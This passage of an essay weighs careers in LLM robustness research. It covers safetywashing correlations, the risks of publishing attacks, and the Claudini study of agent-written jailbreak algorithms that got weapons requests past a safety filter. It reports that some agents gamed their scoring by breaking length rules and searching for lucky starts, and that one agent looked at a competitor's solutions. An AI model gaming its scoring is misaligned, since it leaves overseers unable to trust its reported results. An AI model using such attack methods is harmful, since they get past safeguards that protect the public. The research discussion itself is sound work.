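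Hendrycks and Rando are partly talking about different goals. A guarantee that no attack will work still looks unachievable, given that UK AISI has broken every system it tested. Making attacks slower and harder has proved feasible, and this helps a lot against a novice who gives up after a month, but much less against a government with a staff of experts.

Gleave suggested that bigger models might solve the problem without much help from robustness researchers, noting that more computing power and data had solved other problems that had resisted over a decade of research. But *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) reports that in his own organisation's experiments, size helped mainly by making adversarial training more effective. If this holds for current models, defensive work becomes more productive as models grow, which is a reason to do it.

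### Side effects of publishing attacks

A published attack can help criminals as well as defenders. O'Gara listed this as one downside of robustness research and expected it to matter more as the stakes rose.

*Claudini* (2026) describes attack algorithms written by AI agents, and the researchers released all of the algorithms. They argue that the weaknesses exist anyway, that publishing the attacks helps people build defences, and that withholding them helps only the attackers who would have found the weaknesses regardless. But criminals who can't devise attacks themselves would gain from published ones.

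Their better argument is that the algorithms require access to the target's parameters. Someone with that access can usually remove a model's refusals by retraining it, so a better search algorithm adds little. This argument is weaker for one of their targets, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI built to filter traffic to other models. An attacker can't retrain the copy that a company is running, but can download another copy and test attacks on it.

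Reporting an attack can also lead to a response that hurts honest users. Willison quotes the security specialist Kate Moussouris on the finding that led to the suspension of Fable 5. By her account, the researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws, had it fix them, and then manually turned the output into scripts that test the fixes. She thinks the government's response harmed American cyber defence, because defenders need models for this kind of work. Researchers who find a weakness can't control how officials or companies react, but they can reduce the risk of overreaction by stating plainly what an attacker would gain.

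Better safeguards also let a company sell a model that it might otherwise have kept for vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Greenblatt saw this commercial benefit as a reason to work on misuse at a particular company only to the extent that one wants that company to become more powerful. This is a serious concern for anyone who thinks AI companies are moving too fast. But Grok 4.5 went on sale with weak safeguards, so poor robustness doesn't reliably stop a company from releasing a model.

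### Is a robust model just a more capable one?

If scores on robustness tests simply rise with general ability, companies could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

They tested for this in 2024 with 26 chat models. First they collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and adjusted the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. One combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score:

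$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here *B* is the table of adjusted scores, with one row per model, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights. Finally, they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs as the capability score.

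| Robustness test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote and shared | −31.4% |
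| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks from the automatic search by Zou and colleagues | −28.4% |
| PGD | Small pixel changes calculated to cause errors | −41.8% |

The first four tests mostly measure general ability. AdvGLUE's questions already had a correlation of 61.7% without any attack, so the attacks barely changed what the test measured. More capable models did somewhat worse on the last four. But with only 26 models, any correlation between about −39% and 39% could easily be chance, so the results for human jailbreaks and GCG don't establish a relationship in either direction. The jailbreaks were also prepared in advance rather than adapted to each model.

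Newer studies still find that capability explains little of the difference in safety between models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents are inclined to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than gains in general capability would predict. UK AISI's analysis of a public attack competition found only a slight relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attack.

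The choice of measure can change the answer, though. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its usual score, F1, combines precision with the share of unsafe records detected, and correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that models correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16 with that test. A company could therefore use this one benchmark to argue either that safety follows from capability or that it doesn't.

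A useless strategy can also score well on F1. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and detects every unsafe record. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

Small samples can mislead researchers. With seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off: models that resisted harmful tasks were worse at clearing harmless records (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A newcomer who wants to show that a defence improves safety, and not just capability, should compare the same model with and without the defence.

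### What automation leaves for a newcomer

The agents in *Claudini* did work that would have made a respectable student project a few years earlier. *Claudini* gave an agent more than 30 published attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget. For about 100 rounds, the agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it and read the result. Of 40 weapons-related requests that the agent hadn't seen, the best algorithm from these runs got 32 past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, and the best published one got 19. Other algorithms from the runs succeeded 100% of the time against a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, where earlier methods had reached 82%.

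Most of the gains came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. *Claudini* also cites an earlier benchmark on breaking defences for image classifiers, which gives another reason for caution. The best agents on that benchmark had a success rate of 75% on competition-style exercises but only 21% on defences from real research.

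An agent can now try 100 variations of an attack, and OpenAI already spends heavily on automated attacks before a launch, so a slightly better automatic attack is a less promising first project. *Claudini* argues that no one should believe a new defence works until it has survived an automated search of this kind. A newcomer who re-evaluates a published defence should therefore run one too, alongside an attack of their own design.

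Agents still need someone to choose what they should optimise and to check that they have done it without cheating. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It used longer attack texts than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. Its score improved greatly, but the attacks worked no better on new requests. Another agent looked at a competitor's solutions on the same computers and tried to build on them. Robustness researchers are well suited to catching this kind of behaviour because they are suspicious of good results.

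People are also still needed where success is hard to score. A program can easily check whether a model produced a particular string of words, but not whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. It also takes judgement to decide which attackers are realistic, how many false alarms customers will accept and what to disclose. Most of the problems that Wang, Knight and colleagues call neglected involve such decisions.

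These openings may not last. *Claudini* presents its results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and agents will be much better by the time a student starting a doctorate now finishes it. Other safety research is becoming automated too, so changing fields offers only partial protection. Robustness is probably more vulnerable to automation than most fields because so much of the work consists of raising or lowering a success rate. A newcomer should therefore learn to direct and check agents, and avoid specialising in one family of attacks.

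### Who would do better elsewhere?

Robustness is a good choice for a machine learning student whose supervisor has a measurable question that will still matter when current models are replaced, such as whether different monitors fail on the same attacks. If the only project available is another jailbreak or a small change to an existing defence, the student would do better to work on something else.

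Security engineers often have a better option than robustness research, which is to protect model parameters from theft. Greenblatt considered this work very useful. Someone who has defended networks against governments would probably waste that experience by working on jailbreaks. An engineer who knows about fraud or account abuse is much better suited to misuse work.

For a biologist, the choice depends on how long closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones. If open-weight models will soon give the same dangerous advice, screening DNA orders or preparing for outbreaks will protect people for longer than a better classifier. But few people can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, so a biologist willing to join a testing team may be unusually hard to replace.

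People who want to influence policy should usually measure what models can do before they work on stopping jailbreaks. A commenter told O'Gara that the best reason to care about misuse might be that governments will regulate dangerous models only after someone demonstrates the danger. Greenblatt agreed, but noted that testing for dangerous capabilities helps demonstrate the danger, while building countermeasures doesn't help much.

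Someone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the greater danger should work on misalignment directly, unless they can work on monitors that must withstand a hostile AI. Someone who objects to strengthening the leading AI companies should avoid their safeguards teams, and could test their products from a government institute or a nonprofit instead.

Personal fit can outweigh a moderate difference in importance. Suppose a researcher thinks an average year of work on misalignment does 1.5 times as much good as an average year on robustness. If she would be twice as productive as the average robustness researcher but only average at misalignment work, she would do more good in robustness. She should test her estimate of her productivity with a project of a few months before she commits to either field, since people are poor judges of their ability in a field they haven't tried.
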